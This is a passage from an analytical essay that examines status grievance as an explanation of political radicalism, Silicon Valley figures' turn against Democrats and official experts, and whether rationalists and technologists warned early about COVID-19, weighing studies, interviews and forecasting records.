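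Saudi Arabia provides a rough test of the theory because its economy could employ all the engineers the country trained. If the theory is right, fewer of its militants should be engineers. Gambetta and Hertog combined two sets of Saudi militants and found two engineers among the 20 whose subject they knew. There would have been about nine at the rate for their main list. This supports the theory, but the sample is small. The researchers also inferred the militants' disappointment from the state of the job market, without evidence of what each man had hoped for.

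Deprivation can't be the whole explanation, because doctors and scientists had similar prospects, yet those who joined Islamist movements mostly joined peaceful ones. Among members with degrees in engineering, medicine or science, engineers made up 40 per cent in non-violent groups and 77 per cent in violent ones. Engineers in the West had not been through any comparable job crisis.

The second part of the explanation is therefore a mindset that draws some engineers to movements promising a strict, hierarchical order. Left-wing extremist groups in Europe, Japan and Latin America had almost no engineers, while far-right groups had some. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of the male engineers were both conservative and religious, compared with 11 per cent of the social scientists. First-year and second-year students showed the same pattern, but more weakly, which suggests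 that engineering attracts people with this mindset more than it instils it.

Gambetta and Hertog developed the argument in their 2016 book *Engineers of Jihad*, which enlarged the two lists to 497 and 344 people. The share of engineers in Muslim countries hardly changed, at 44.9 per cent. According to a review by Youssef Cherif, the book identifies three traits that violent Islamists share with right-wing extremists and that many engineers also have:

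- a strong sense of disgust
- a need for closure, meaning a wish for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity
- a preoccupation with the boundary between one's own group and outsiders

Some of the book's best evidence for the mindset comes from comparing two Palestinian groups. Engineers made up 38 per cent of the Hamas fighters whose education the book examines, but only 11.7 per cent of those from Fatah, which is secular. Both groups recruited from the same troubled economy, so deprivation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

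The evidence for the three traits is thinner. Cherif regrets that the surveys behind them are limited in reach and that neither researcher seems to have talked to the radicals. He also objects to portraying engineers as militants who never give up, since many later took up peaceful politics. Hamadi Jebali, who spent 15 years in jail for presumed terrorism, later became prime minister of Tunisia. His career would fit the theory of blocked status if gaining a place in the system made him less hostile to it, but a single career can't establish that.

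### Why the finding reveals little about ordinary engineers

None of this is evidence that ordinary engineers are resentful or inclined to extremism. Gambetta and Hertog describe the number of militants as minuscule compared with the number of engineers. If ten in every million other graduates joined a violent group, and engineers were three and a half times as likely to do so, only 35 in every million engineers would join.

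The mindset explanation doesn't apply easily to the technology industry either. Programmers today mostly hold liberal views, whereas the militants wanted a strict religious society. The American engineers in the 1984 survey were academics. An engineer who distrusts the government may simply have seen it fail, and using the terrorism research to explain his distrust insults him without evidence.

The militants in the research came largely from would-be elites, which implies that talent and education don't protect people from feeling cheated of status. They may even make the feeling worse by raising expectations.

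### The Need for Chaos

In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) asked people directly about their feelings, which Gambetta and Hertog had to guess from people's degrees and home countries. They define the Need for Chaos as a desire to destroy the established order and start again, and they expected to find it in people who crave status but feel pushed to the margins.

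Their scale has seven statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one, the respondent thinks about political and social institutions and "cannot help thinking 'just let them all burn'". Another reads "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things." The researchers ran eight surveys in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in all. In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one step above strong disagreement with everything. Only a small minority scored high.

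Unlike ordinary partisans, high scorers were more willing to share hostile rumours about both Democrats and Republicans, including their own party. They did so to mobilise people against politicians on both sides. They were no more likely than others to share a rumour because they thought it was true.

One survey tested the link with blocked status by measuring how willing people were to take risks to gain status, how lonely they felt, and where they placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of job security and respect. People willing to take such risks scored higher on the Need for Chaos. This relationship was stronger among those who felt lonely or placed themselves low on the ladder, and it disappeared among those who placed themselves at the top.

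Another survey, of about 2,200 white and Black Americans, compared different kinds of grievance. The strongest predictor of a high score was people's feeling that their own deserved place in society was being taken away. Feeling held back from a place they had never had was a weaker predictor, and grievances about their group hardly predicted the score. Even the strongest link was modest. People whose sense of personal loss was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.05 higher, a fifth of the typical spread in scores.

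The order of events is also uncertain. A man who talks about burning everything down may lose his friends because of it and then feel lonely. Petersen and colleagues report some experimental evidence that marginalisation raises the score, but most of their results are correlations.

Later work has raised doubts about what the scale measures. In *Mindset to gain?*, Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) used the scale in two 2023 surveys of 2,704 and 3,002 American adults. About a quarter of participants scored zero and half scored 0.10 or less. They agreed most with the statements about discontent with institutions and least with the one about destruction in general, so a middling score may reflect ordinary dissatisfaction with politics. Fitz and colleagues borrow a phrase from earlier research to describe people who want chaos as "a divergent set of malcontents", not all of whom want destruction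 for its own sake.

They also ran an experiment in which participants imagined that a budget dispute in Congress would affect six million jobs, and chose between two deals. One would save two million jobs for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all six million and otherwise saved none. Most people chose the safe deal when the description was about jobs saved, and most gambled when it was about jobs lost. The highest scorers on the Need for Chaos did the opposite, and were about 20 percentage points less likely to gamble when they read about losses. Someone who only wanted to wreck the system would have had no reason to become more cautious. But few participants scored high enough to show this reversal, so the result is tentative.

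### People who are rich but feel disrespected

Some evidence suggests that the Need for Chaos could occur among the rich. Relative deprivation depends on expectations, and a billionaire can have very high ones. Fitz and colleagues found no link between the Need for Chaos and income. Petersen and colleagues suggest that growing inequality makes even well-off people feel that others are overtaking them. Their finding about personal loss also fits a once-celebrated founder who now reads that he is a menace.

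Some evidence points the other way. In Petersen and colleagues' survey, wanting status did not predict a wish for chaos among people who felt they were at the top of society. Fitz and colleagues found no link between the Need for Chaos and perceived social status, but they adjusted for many more traits, so the two results are hard to compare. High scorers in their surveys were also less comfortable with numbers than others, which does not seem typical of engineers.

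Much depends on what a rich person would mean by "the top", because the ladder combines job security and respect, which usually go together but may not for a billionaire. He might put himself at the top because of his fortune and still feel despised. Petersen and colleagues' surveys did not single out such people, so they leave the question open.

They also found that white men react more strongly than other groups to most kinds of status grievance, but the difference was not statistically reliable for the loss of one's own status, which is the grievance in question here. The finding therefore doesn't fill the gap, even though many prominent technology investors are white men.

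High scorers also differ in their aims from a technology investor who pays for one party's campaign and advises its president. The scale measures hostility to the whole political order, and high scorers attacked both parties. The investor may resent the people in charge just as bitterly, but he wants to run the institutions, or at least choose who does, rather than cause chaos.

### Andreessen's "Deal"

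Andreessen has given the most detailed account of such a grievance from inside the industry. In an interview with the Hoover Institution after the 2024 election, he described an unspoken bargain he calls "the Deal". In the 1990s, he said, everyone in Silicon Valley assumed that a founder could build a company, create jobs, make a fortune and eventually give the money away. In return, the founder would have the world's approval, and his obituary would call him an entrepreneur and a philanthropist.

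The government was part of the bargain. Andreessen recalled that Bill Clinton was thrilled after the two held the first presidential webcast in 1996, and that American officials helped technology companies that ran into trouble abroad. Founders were invited to the White House and Davos. Andreessen replied "It's amazing" when the interviewer remarked that founders got rich and had their vanity flattered.

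Andreessen dates the collapse of the Deal to 2013. Young employees who he believes were radicalised at college began pressing social media companies, including Facebook, where he sat on the board, to police hate speech and misinformation. He now sees this as the start of political censorship. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he accused the Biden administration of "seething contempt" for technology. He gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump in 2024.

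The table sets his account beside the case that Gambetta and Hertog describe.

| Step | Engineering graduates in the Middle East | Founders in Andreessen's account |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | A good job and high standing in return for talent and hard work | Wealth, freedom to build and public honour in return for useful companies and philanthropy |
| Denied reward | Too few jobs, with corrupt officials controlling many of them | Criticism and political pressure in place of praise |
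| Blame | Corrupt, repressive governments | Radical graduates and the Biden administration |
| Response | Joining opposition movements, some of them violent | Supporting Trump |

The founders resemble the graduates only in the pattern. The graduates lost their livelihoods and had few peaceful ways to protest, whereas the founders lost esteem and official favour but kept their companies and could pay for election campaigns. The Free Press asked Andreessen whether he was a turncoat or a man who had seen through a corrupt elite and joined a new "counter-elite", and he answered "Both." His answer expressed a wish to replace the people in charge, which fits the fourth step better than it fits the Need for Chaos.

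The dates fit less well. Andreessen supported the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012, when by his own account the Deal was still working. He supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, three years after he says it began to break down, and said he was horrified by Trump at the time. Resentment can build slowly, but his quarrel with the Biden administration over AI and cryptocurrency fits the timing of his final break at least as well.

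By 2023, Andreessen still claimed the honour the Deal offered but no longer accepted that he had to earn it by giving money away. According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's perversion of philanthropy* (2023), his manifesto treats making money as philanthropy, even if the founder gives none of it away. He may have dropped the old terms because he thought the other side had broken them.

### The fall in public trust

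Technology companies did lose public esteem. In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that in 2011, three times as many Americans thought technology companies more trustworthy than average as thought them less trustworthy. Now they rank the industry above health insurers and drug companies, which are themselves poorly regarded. He also quotes a survey by Brookings Institution researchers, who found that confidence had fallen in many institutions, but furthest and most widely in technology companies.

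These figures support the second step of Andreessen's story and weaken the third. Krugman points out that confidence fell in every group the Brookings researchers examined, whether by age, race, gender, education or party. People who never went to university also turned against the industry, so radical graduates can't be the only ones who did. Andreessen could reply that graduates inside the companies and the press began the criticism and everyone else picked it up from them. The surveys don't rule this out, but they don't support it either.

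The public may also have had good reasons to stop honouring founders. Krugman mentions evidence that social media harms children, and argues that companies with near-monopolies have let their products get worse while taking more from their users. If he is right, the public kept its side of the Deal, because the founders' companies had stopped earning that honour.

According to Krugman, the Biden administration tried to treat technology as an ordinary industry that needs ordinary oversight, and technology leaders were outraged because they consider themselves special. Krugman is a firm opponent of Trump, and he offers no direct evidence of what any founder felt. But he and Andreessen both think that founders had a privileged position and reacted angrily when they lost it, though they disagree about whether the founders deserved that position.

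### Reid Hoffman's partial agreement

Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a major Democratic donor, accepts part of the complaint. In July 2025 he said on a podcast that Democrats "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" by attacking cryptocurrency and large technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats just said the party*). His criticism carries some weight because it was aimed at his own side, but he isn't neutral on regulation. He invests in technology, and in the same conversation he praised Texas for rules that suited a self-driving truck company he had backed.

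Hoffman's version is also narrower than Andreessen's. He was talking about policies that made it harder to build large companies, and did not mention a broken promise of honour. A founder could object to those policies without feeling insulted.

Hoffman's loyalty to the Democrats is a bigger problem for the theory. He worked in the same industry and lived through the same fall in public esteem, yet kept giving to the party. According to the Ash Center's *How Did the Democrats Lose Silicon Valley?*, nearly everyone in Silicon Valley seemed to back the Democrats in 2011. By Trump's second term, Musk, Thiel and Andreessen strongly supported him, while Altman and Zuckerberg had only moved away from the Democrats. Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the Valley had split into two halves with separate dinner parties (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is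 split in half*). A slight shared by the whole industry can't by itself explain why only some people changed sides. People in the industry must also have differed in temperament, prior politics or what they stood to lose.

### Why a grievance is weak evidence of its own cause

Andreessen's account is good evidence of how he now sees his past, but much weaker evidence of why he changed his mind. Even if he is sincere, he may have found his reasons after making the decision, as people often do. He told the story after he had switched, when he was spending about half his days at Trump's Florida estate. A story about betrayed loyalty is also more flattering than one about protecting investments.

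He has given several explanations, too. He stressed activist employees and censorship in an interview with the Hoover Institution. He told The Free Press about years of confusion after Trump's first victory, followed by reading that included James Burnham, a former communist who argued that a small elite rules every society. He also called the 2024 election existential for AI, cryptocurrency and start-ups, the businesses in which his firm invests. All of these may have influenced him, but the interviews don't show which mattered most, and he may not know himself.

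The Deal is harder to check than a broken employment contract because, as Andreessen says, nobody wrote it down. A founder who remembers an unspoken promise of public honour may be describing what people assumed in the 1990s, or what he has since come to feel they owed him.

Andreessen gains little by admitting how much he enjoyed the flattery, so his remark that it was "amazing" is fairly good evidence that status mattered to him. His claim that others broke the bargain needs more support because it helps his case.

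Records from 2013, such as emails and board minutes, would show whether he felt betrayed then or only later. Comparing founders would be better still. If wounded pride causes the change, founders who suffered years of bad press should have moved to the right even when no new rule threatened their business. If financial interest causes it, cryptocurrency investors should have moved even when their press coverage was favorable.

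## The COVID-19 warnings of early 2020 and trust in official expertise

The first months of the COVID-19 pandemic left a better record than Andreessen's story of the Deal, which he told years after the events, because technologists, officials and reporters published their views at the time. Some technologists warned early of a disaster that most people thought unlikely, and several of them were also furious with the press and the health agencies. Their admirers still cite the episode as a reason to trust them on other subjects.

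### From the first warnings to the emergency

On 20 January 2020 China confirmed that the new virus spread between people, and on 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency. That day Srinivasan posted predictions on Twitter, which the entrepreneur Marc Cenedella (2022) collected. Srinivasan wrote that the time to "overreact" was before the virus became a pandemic, and he predicted a rise in face masks and remote work. He also accused some American journalists of playing down the problem the way Chinese state media did. The next day the news site Vox answered "No" to the question in its tweet *Is this going to be a deadly pandemic?* (2020).

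On 13 February Recode, Vox's technology section, published an article headlined "'No handshakes, please': The tech industry is terrified of the coronavirus". According to Stanford Global Health's (2020) summary, local officials thought the virus was contained for now, but the industry was worried anyway. The quoted words came from a sign on the doors of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Srinivasan had once worked. VICE's *Can handshakes spread coronavirus* covered the story and said the business leaders had "no medical expertise to speak of". The United States then had 14 confirmed cases, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was not telling people to avoid contact with those who had no symptoms.

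Srinivasan publicly attacked the reporters. In an April episode of This Week in Startups, *Balaji Srinivasan on Recode incident, techlash history, potential COVID-19 endgames & more* (2020), he explained his reaction to an interview request from Recode's Shirin Ghaffary, criticised "corporate journalism" and called for citizen journalists to replace it. He later told Cenedella that the experience had confirmed that employees of the established media were "not just evil, but stupid", because they had mocked a danger to themselves.

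He had some cause for anger, since one reporter had called him "bubble boy" and he was right about the danger. But he had compared journalists to Chinese state media two weeks before the Recode article appeared, so the article can't have caused his hostility, though it may have deepened it.

Official warnings became much stronger on 25 February, when Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and the only question was when. The country then had only a few dozen confirmed cases, as Janzer (2020) notes in the Columbia Journalism Review. By then the handshake sign looked less silly, and *Tech companies can track your panicky coronavirus searches*, a column reprinted in the Macau Daily Times, suggested taking such decisions seriously. The firm was right about the threat, but avoiding handshakes was a weak precaution because the virus turned out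 to spread mainly through the air. On 6 March President Trump still called the virus a problem that "came out of nowhere". The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March, and the United States declared a national emergency two days later.

### The lesson Scott Aaronson drew

On 4 February 2020, a friend asked the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson about the virus. He replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the new disease was worth watching. By the time he described the exchange in a blog post of 30 March, *On “armchair epidemiology”*, both the friend's parents had COVID-19.

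Aaronson then wrote, mostly in capitals, the email he wished he had sent. In it, he told his friend to ignore official pronouncements and listen to "contrarian, rationalist nerds and tech tycoons on social media". He named Srinivasan, Bill Gates, the investor Paul Graham, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, among others, and specifically excluded Musk.

Many readers took this to mean that clever outsiders who reason for themselves do better than experts. Aaronson objected the next day that he had meant something narrower. He had lost faith in the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but had become more confident that he could recognise individuals with good judgement, whether epidemiologists or technologists. In the comments he praised medical experts who had been right very early, such as former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, and regretted that such people seldom held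 power at the agencies. He would rather trust one expert whose reasoning he could follow than a thousand-person organisation open to political pressure.

This distrust is based on an institution's record, but the same discussion contains resentment. Aaronson wrote that he could never forgive the members of SneerClub, an online forum that mocks rationalists, for ridiculing the people he thought had seen the danger most clearly.

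The quarrel soon grew to include The New York Times. The paper had planned an article about Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular among rationalists. According to Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, the article was going to be largely positive and about how early he had seen the threat of COVID-19. Alexander deleted the blog in June 2020 because the paper intended to reveal his real name. In *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley’s War Against the Media*, the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote that Srinivasan, Graham and others then treated the Times as a stand-in for every gatekeeper who decides what people may say.

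The article, published in February 2021, was critical and did not mention the virus. In *On standing up sans backbone*, Aaronson announced that he would no longer work with its reporter but would still talk to other journalists. Srinivasan condemned employees of the established media as a class.

### Whether LessWrong was early

Rationalists often say that LessWrong "called COVID early". Since about 2020, people in and around effective altruism have argued over whether it did. The table compares some of the community's actions with what others were doing.

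| Date in 2020 | Officials, press and public | Rationalists and effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 24–27 January | In a poll, 37 per cent of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States | A few people post warnings on forums and forecasting sites |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts think a pandemic is now likely | LessWrong has one cautious post about the virus, by a self-described prepper |
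| 17 February | Share prices are close to their record high | The blogger Jacob Falkovich sells a tenth of his shares |
| 25 February | The CDC warns of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency | On LessWrong, the top answer about when to cancel a workshop relies on CDC guidance |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine | |
| 27–28 February | Italy has locked down several towns | Falkovich urges readers to prepare, first on his blog and then on LessWrong |

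Falkovich's post, *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), became the best-known warning on the forum, though it appeared two days after the CDC's warning. He compared people who ignored the virus to people who stay in a smoke-filled room until someone else gets up, and he offered to get up first. He had sold shares, stocked a month of necessities and put off booking flights. The post was late as a forecast, but it may have helped readers who had seen the news and were embarrassed to act on it.

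Defenders of the community reply that posts on one forum are a poor measure of what its members did. Many discussed the virus on Twitter or made private plans, and some reportedly decided in advance whom they wanted to be locked down with. Falkovich's sale was also well timed, since American shares soon fell by about a third. Defenders add that critics cite the few alarmed newspaper articles and overlook the many calm ones. They accept that people in Taiwan reacted faster, but don't believe that Western officials or the Western public did.

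Both sides are choosing examples from a confused period. The dates rule out the strong claim that LessWrong warned people while everyone else was silent, but they don't show that its members were slower than other people, because nobody surveyed them at the time.

### Health agencies, newspapers and the public

Whether the outsiders were early depends on the comparison, and they were not ahead of epidemiologists. *Experts shmexperts* (2020), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares tweets by Imperial College London's disease institute with Hanson's. Imperial was discussing the outbreak before 20 January, but Barak could find nothing about it from Hanson before that date. On 25 January Imperial estimated that each infected person passed the virus to 2.6 others. An epidemic shrinks only if each case causes fewer than one new case, so control measures would have to prevent more than 1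 − 1/2.6, or about 62 per cent, of transmission. Anyone who read this estimate could see by late January that containment would be very hard.

Barak's test is small because he compared only one institute with one contrarian and stopped at 14 February. But the outsiders relied on specialists too. The reading list for *All about the Coronavirus*, an Andreessen Horowitz podcast from late January, includes papers in medical and scientific journals. The technologists were mostly repeating scientists' findings with more urgency.

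The agencies did worse than the outsiders on practical advice and testing. The CDC sent out faulty test kits, and FDA rules kept other laboratories from filling the gap quickly. The CDC also told healthy people not to wear masks, while many rationalists recommended them. Aaronson thought the authorities had lied about masks to save supplies for health workers. Alexander had suspected the same, but in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, written in April 2020, he reports that the CDC had given similar advice for ten years, including during earlier outbreaks. He blames a habit in medicine of treating anything without good randomised trials as ineffective. Worries about supply may still have played a part in 2020, but his check shows that people can easily mistake advice based on a bad rule for a lie.

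In Britain, the outsiders' best evidence is the testimony of Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, who credits rationalists with persuading him that policy had to change. *How we failed*, a review of the community's record by two of its members, Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, also mentions his role. His testimony shows that the rationalists had influence, but not that they were first. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and effective altruist, read the advice from the British government's scientific advisers and judged it to be weeks ahead of his own community's discussions. The government still didn't announce a lockdown until 23 March, so ministers may have been slower than their scientists.

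Newspapers are easier to criticize. Alexander lists headlines that called the fear a panic or flu the real threat. Vox ruled out a deadly pandemic on 31 January, but on 6 February it published a much better article by Kelsey Piper. She thought a nightmare pandemic unlikely but possible, and argued that telling people not to worry could do harm. Most coverage dealt with individual cases and cancelled events, but a careful reader could have learned about the danger from the press in early February, and the outsiders' advantage here was noticing which articles mattered.

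The public was more worried than the story of a few lone people sounding the alarm implies. Shops in several North American cities ran out of masks in January. In a Canadian poll late that month, 49 per cent of people thought the virus threatened the world, though only 16 per cent thought it threatened themselves or their families. People can tell a pollster they are worried without acting on it, and in an American poll many also said they were worried about Ebola and Zika. But by the end of February, about when LessWrong became alarmed, shoppers were emptying shelves of toilet paper and bottled water.

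### Acting on a small chance

Alexander defends the outsiders differently. He thinks nobody predicted the pandemic well. On 20 February the "superforecasters", people with excellent records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, gave only a 3 per cent chance of 200,000 cases a month later, and the actual number was higher. In his view the outsiders estimated the odds no better than the experts but responded to them more sensibly, by asking what precautions a 10 per cent chance of disaster justified.

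His evidence is a survey he once ran on a rationalist forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Frequent users, many of whom had signed up to be frozen, gave it a 12 per cent chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in signing up gave it 15 per cent. The frequent users were more willing to act on a small chance of success, as people using expected-value reasoning would be.

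This would explain why Piper gave good advice while expecting the pandemic not to happen. But Alexander has no figures for what Srinivasan, Hanson or the others believed in January 2020, so he can't show that they shared the experts' odds. His account also gives little support to people who want credit for foresight. His own post of 2 March, *Coronavirus* (2020), is a modest example of acting under uncertainty. It helped readers prepare but asked them not to let it overrule government agencies.

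### Alarms that people forget

Aaronson had listed unconventional people who turned out to be right, and David Karger, a reader of his post, asked how many others had been wrong. Aaronson answered that those who were wrong should lose credit, and that those who were right for the right reasons should get more. This is a fair rule for judging individuals, but it doesn't support trusting "contrarian nerds" as a group, because Aaronson wrote his list after the outcome was known.

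Readers can learn little from a single correct alarm, even about the person who raised it. Suppose one commentator raises the alarm about nine in ten new outbreaks, whatever they are like. Another does so for nine in ten outbreaks that become pandemics but only one in ten that don't. Each had a 90 per cent chance of warning about COVID-19, so a reader can't use that warning to tell them apart. The reader would have to know what they had said about outbreaks that didn't become pandemics. For any one of those, the first commentator is nine times as likely as the second to have raised a false alarm.

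The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, one of the people Alexander most admires for their COVID-19 warnings in early 2020, warned in 2014 that Ebola might infect a million people within months, quoting a CDC projection. There were about 30,000 cases. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because Tufekci was only saying that the world should prepare for the possibility, and warnings like hers may have helped to contain the disease. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning her warning about COVID-19 was not a successful prediction either. If a person gives many dangers a 10 per cent chance each, about one in ten should happen, and checking this requires looking at all of that person's warnings.

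Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found a similar problem among economists when they analysed Wall Street Journal forecasts of interest rates and inflation in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). According to Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, with six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts were off by 41.5 per cent, compared with an average of 17.4 per cent for the others. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly forecast high inflation after a jeans maker told him he couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Forecasters who overreact to such signals make more bold forecasts, and a few of those forecasts come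 true.

The comparison with pandemic warnings is imperfect. An economist's forecast is a best guess, so a large error counts against it, whereas a person who warns of a 10 per cent risk expects no disaster nine times in ten. But the study still shows why admirers should consider more than a forecaster's one famous success.

Cenedella credits Srinivasan with seven correct predictions out of seven, but Srinivasan said only that many of them were likely if the virus proved as important as it might. Some were also loosely worded. For example, he wrote that robotics and telepresence could allow many more jobs to be "teleoperated", and Cenedella counts the growth of ordinary remote office work as fulfilling this prediction.

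In March 2023 Srinivasan made a prediction that was much easier to check. James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user, had offered to bet $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Srinivasan accepted, on terms that required bitcoin to reach $1 million, about 38 times its price at the time, within 90 days. When he conceded early, the price had risen by about 10 per cent, to $28,710, according to Slashdot's *Balaji Srinivasan Closes Out $1 Million Bitcoin Bet Early*. He paid a total of $1.5 million to bitcoin developers, a poverty charity and Medlock.

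Srinivasan explained, as Econlib's betting economist Bryan Caplan never had to, why he had lost.

In a blog post that Quartz quotes, he wrote that he had spent the money to send a "provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy. A costly signal is an act too expensive for someone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses. The payment is therefore good evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right, and the hyperinflation did not come.

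Caplan had won 21 public bets on a wide range of topics and lost none, yet he admitted that he had not foreseen the pandemic. A long record is much better evidence of judgement than one dramatic success, but it may not show how well someone can foresee rare events.

People remember the successes more readily partly because being early became prestigious. *Apocalípticos expertos de Silicon Valley se reivindican*, a New York Times article published in Spanish by Panamá América, reported that the date someone began preparing had become a mark of status in Silicon Valley. This gave people a reason to remember their first worries as earlier and firmer than they were. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* shows a better practice. He published predictions about the pandemic in April 2020, two LessWrong users answered the same questions, and he later graded all three sets of predictions, including the misses.

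### How much distrust the record supports

The agencies' failures are a reason to be less confident that they will act quickly on incomplete evidence, and particularly that they will relax their own rules in an emergency, but not a reason to ignore everything they publish. Kulveit and Leech call that mistake "inverse gullibility". They found the FDA's summaries of COVID-19 research often good and its policy guidance much worse, but saw people in their community dismiss both. They also thought the community reacted well in February 2020 but was slow to relax in 2021, when vaccinated people still avoided fairly safe outdoor activities.

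Barak points out that in 2019 experts had described the danger of a new respiratory virus, and that the American government had a 69-page pandemic plan but didn't follow it. He argues that countries that had reformed their institutions after the 2003 SARS epidemic generally did better because they listened to specialists. If he is right, the remedy is to give competent experts more authority. Srinivasan drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In Reason's March 2020 interview, *Balaji Srinivasan*, he blamed the government, above all the FDA, and hoped the crisis would speed up decentralisation, which fits his plans for new states. The bad decisions of early 2020 are compatible with both conclusions, so they don't show which is better.

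A layperson may struggle to follow Aaronson's advice to trust individuals with sound reasoning, because it requires judging whose reasoning is sound. In March 2020 Aaron Ginn, a Silicon Valley technologist, published "Evidence over hysteria", an article arguing that the media had stirred up a panic. He cited the CDC, Johns Hopkins and the WHO, but a leading biologist found "glaring flaws" in the article, according to TheBlaze's *Platform deletes controversial article arguing the media has incited a coronavirus 'hysteria'*. By Ginn's count, the article had 2.6 million views in less than a day.

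## How distrust and grievance become public positions

Barak and Srinivasan drew opposite lessons from the official failures of early 2020. A person who distrusts an institution can try to reform it, replace it, leave it or give it one narrow job. Five well-known technologists have made very different choices, though all are scathing about the institutions around them.

| Person | Catastrophe he fears | Institutions he blames | Remedy |
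|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | A world government that halts progress and leaves nowhere to flee to | Regulators, international bodies and people who warn of AI | Resist global regulation and keep building |
| Marc Andreessen | A government that controls AI through two or three favoured companies | The Biden administration and federal agencies | Elect friendlier politicians and regulate little |
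| Balaji Srinivasan | Disorder in America and total state control in China | The federal government, the press and universities | Leave, and found new states |
| Elon Musk | AI that escapes control or serves the wrong people | Rival AI companies, above all Google and OpenAI | Some regulation, and an AI company of his own |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI that kills everyone | AI companies and the governments that let them continue | An international halt that governments enforce |

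### Thiel and the world without an exit

Thiel gave his Nashville lectures on four consecutive Monday evenings in the city's Masonic lodge. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complains that after some six hours Thiel had not delivered what the title promised. According to Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, guards made the audience hand over notebooks, pens and even Bibles at the door. Recordings leaked anyway. In a passage that Tuddenham quotes, Thiel said the pope had needed "something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals" and had found it in AI. At a festival in Aspen that June, he had accused the pope of unwittingly serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, according to Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*.

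Thiel explained more fully why he finds regulation so frightening in an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution. He said that novelists who imagined an Antichrist around 1900 could not explain why people would submit to him. In his view, nuclear weapons supplied the explanation, because people who fear the end of the world may accept a world authority in return for "peace and safety", a biblical phrase he treats as the Antichrist's slogan. Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that some technologies may be too dangerous without effective global governance. Thiel objected that to stop everyone from programming a forbidden AI, a global government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and nobody could move to a freer country because "there would be no outside left".

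A year later, in lectures in San Francisco, Peter Thiel called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

Thiel told the Hoover interviewer that people should worry about both AI and the Antichrist, but be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". That neglect is a reason to give the Antichrist more attention, but it isn't evidence that the Antichrist is the greater danger.

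Thiel's argument is weakest when it moves from regulation to world government. Nearly every country has joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and international inspectors have visited reactors for decades, yet no world government has resulted. He could answer that bomb fuel is rare and fairly easy to detect, while AI is software that people can copy.

### What Andreessen heard at the White House

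Andreessen fears a government that decides who may build AI. His main evidence is what he says he heard in May 2024, when he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff. He described the meetings to The New York Times in January 2025, in an interview that Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints. He said officials told them that AI would belong to "two or three large companies" under direct government control, and that there would be no start-ups. By his account, when the partners asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it is only mathematics and code on the internet, the officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reports that when Joe Rogan asked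 what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

The partners' first public version was milder. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the July 2024 podcast in which they explained their support for Trump and complained that the White House overestimated what it knew, including that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That was a common forecast at the time, because training large models cost so much. By January, they were describing a plan to make the forecast come true. An official could have said both things, and the partners may have been discreet in July, but the more dramatic version came after their candidate had won.

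Altman disputed Andreessen's description, as TechCrunch reported. His denial isn't neutral, because OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the favoured companies.

The Biden administration's published policies don't match the threat either. Its executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to get a licence. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being. The published record suggests that Andreessen mistook some officials' opinions for settled policy, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because the officials may have been describing what they hoped to do in a second term.

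At most, the meetings decided his vote. They can't have caused his dislike of regulation, because his manifesto, which 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* dates to October 2023, had already blamed regulation for holding humanity back.

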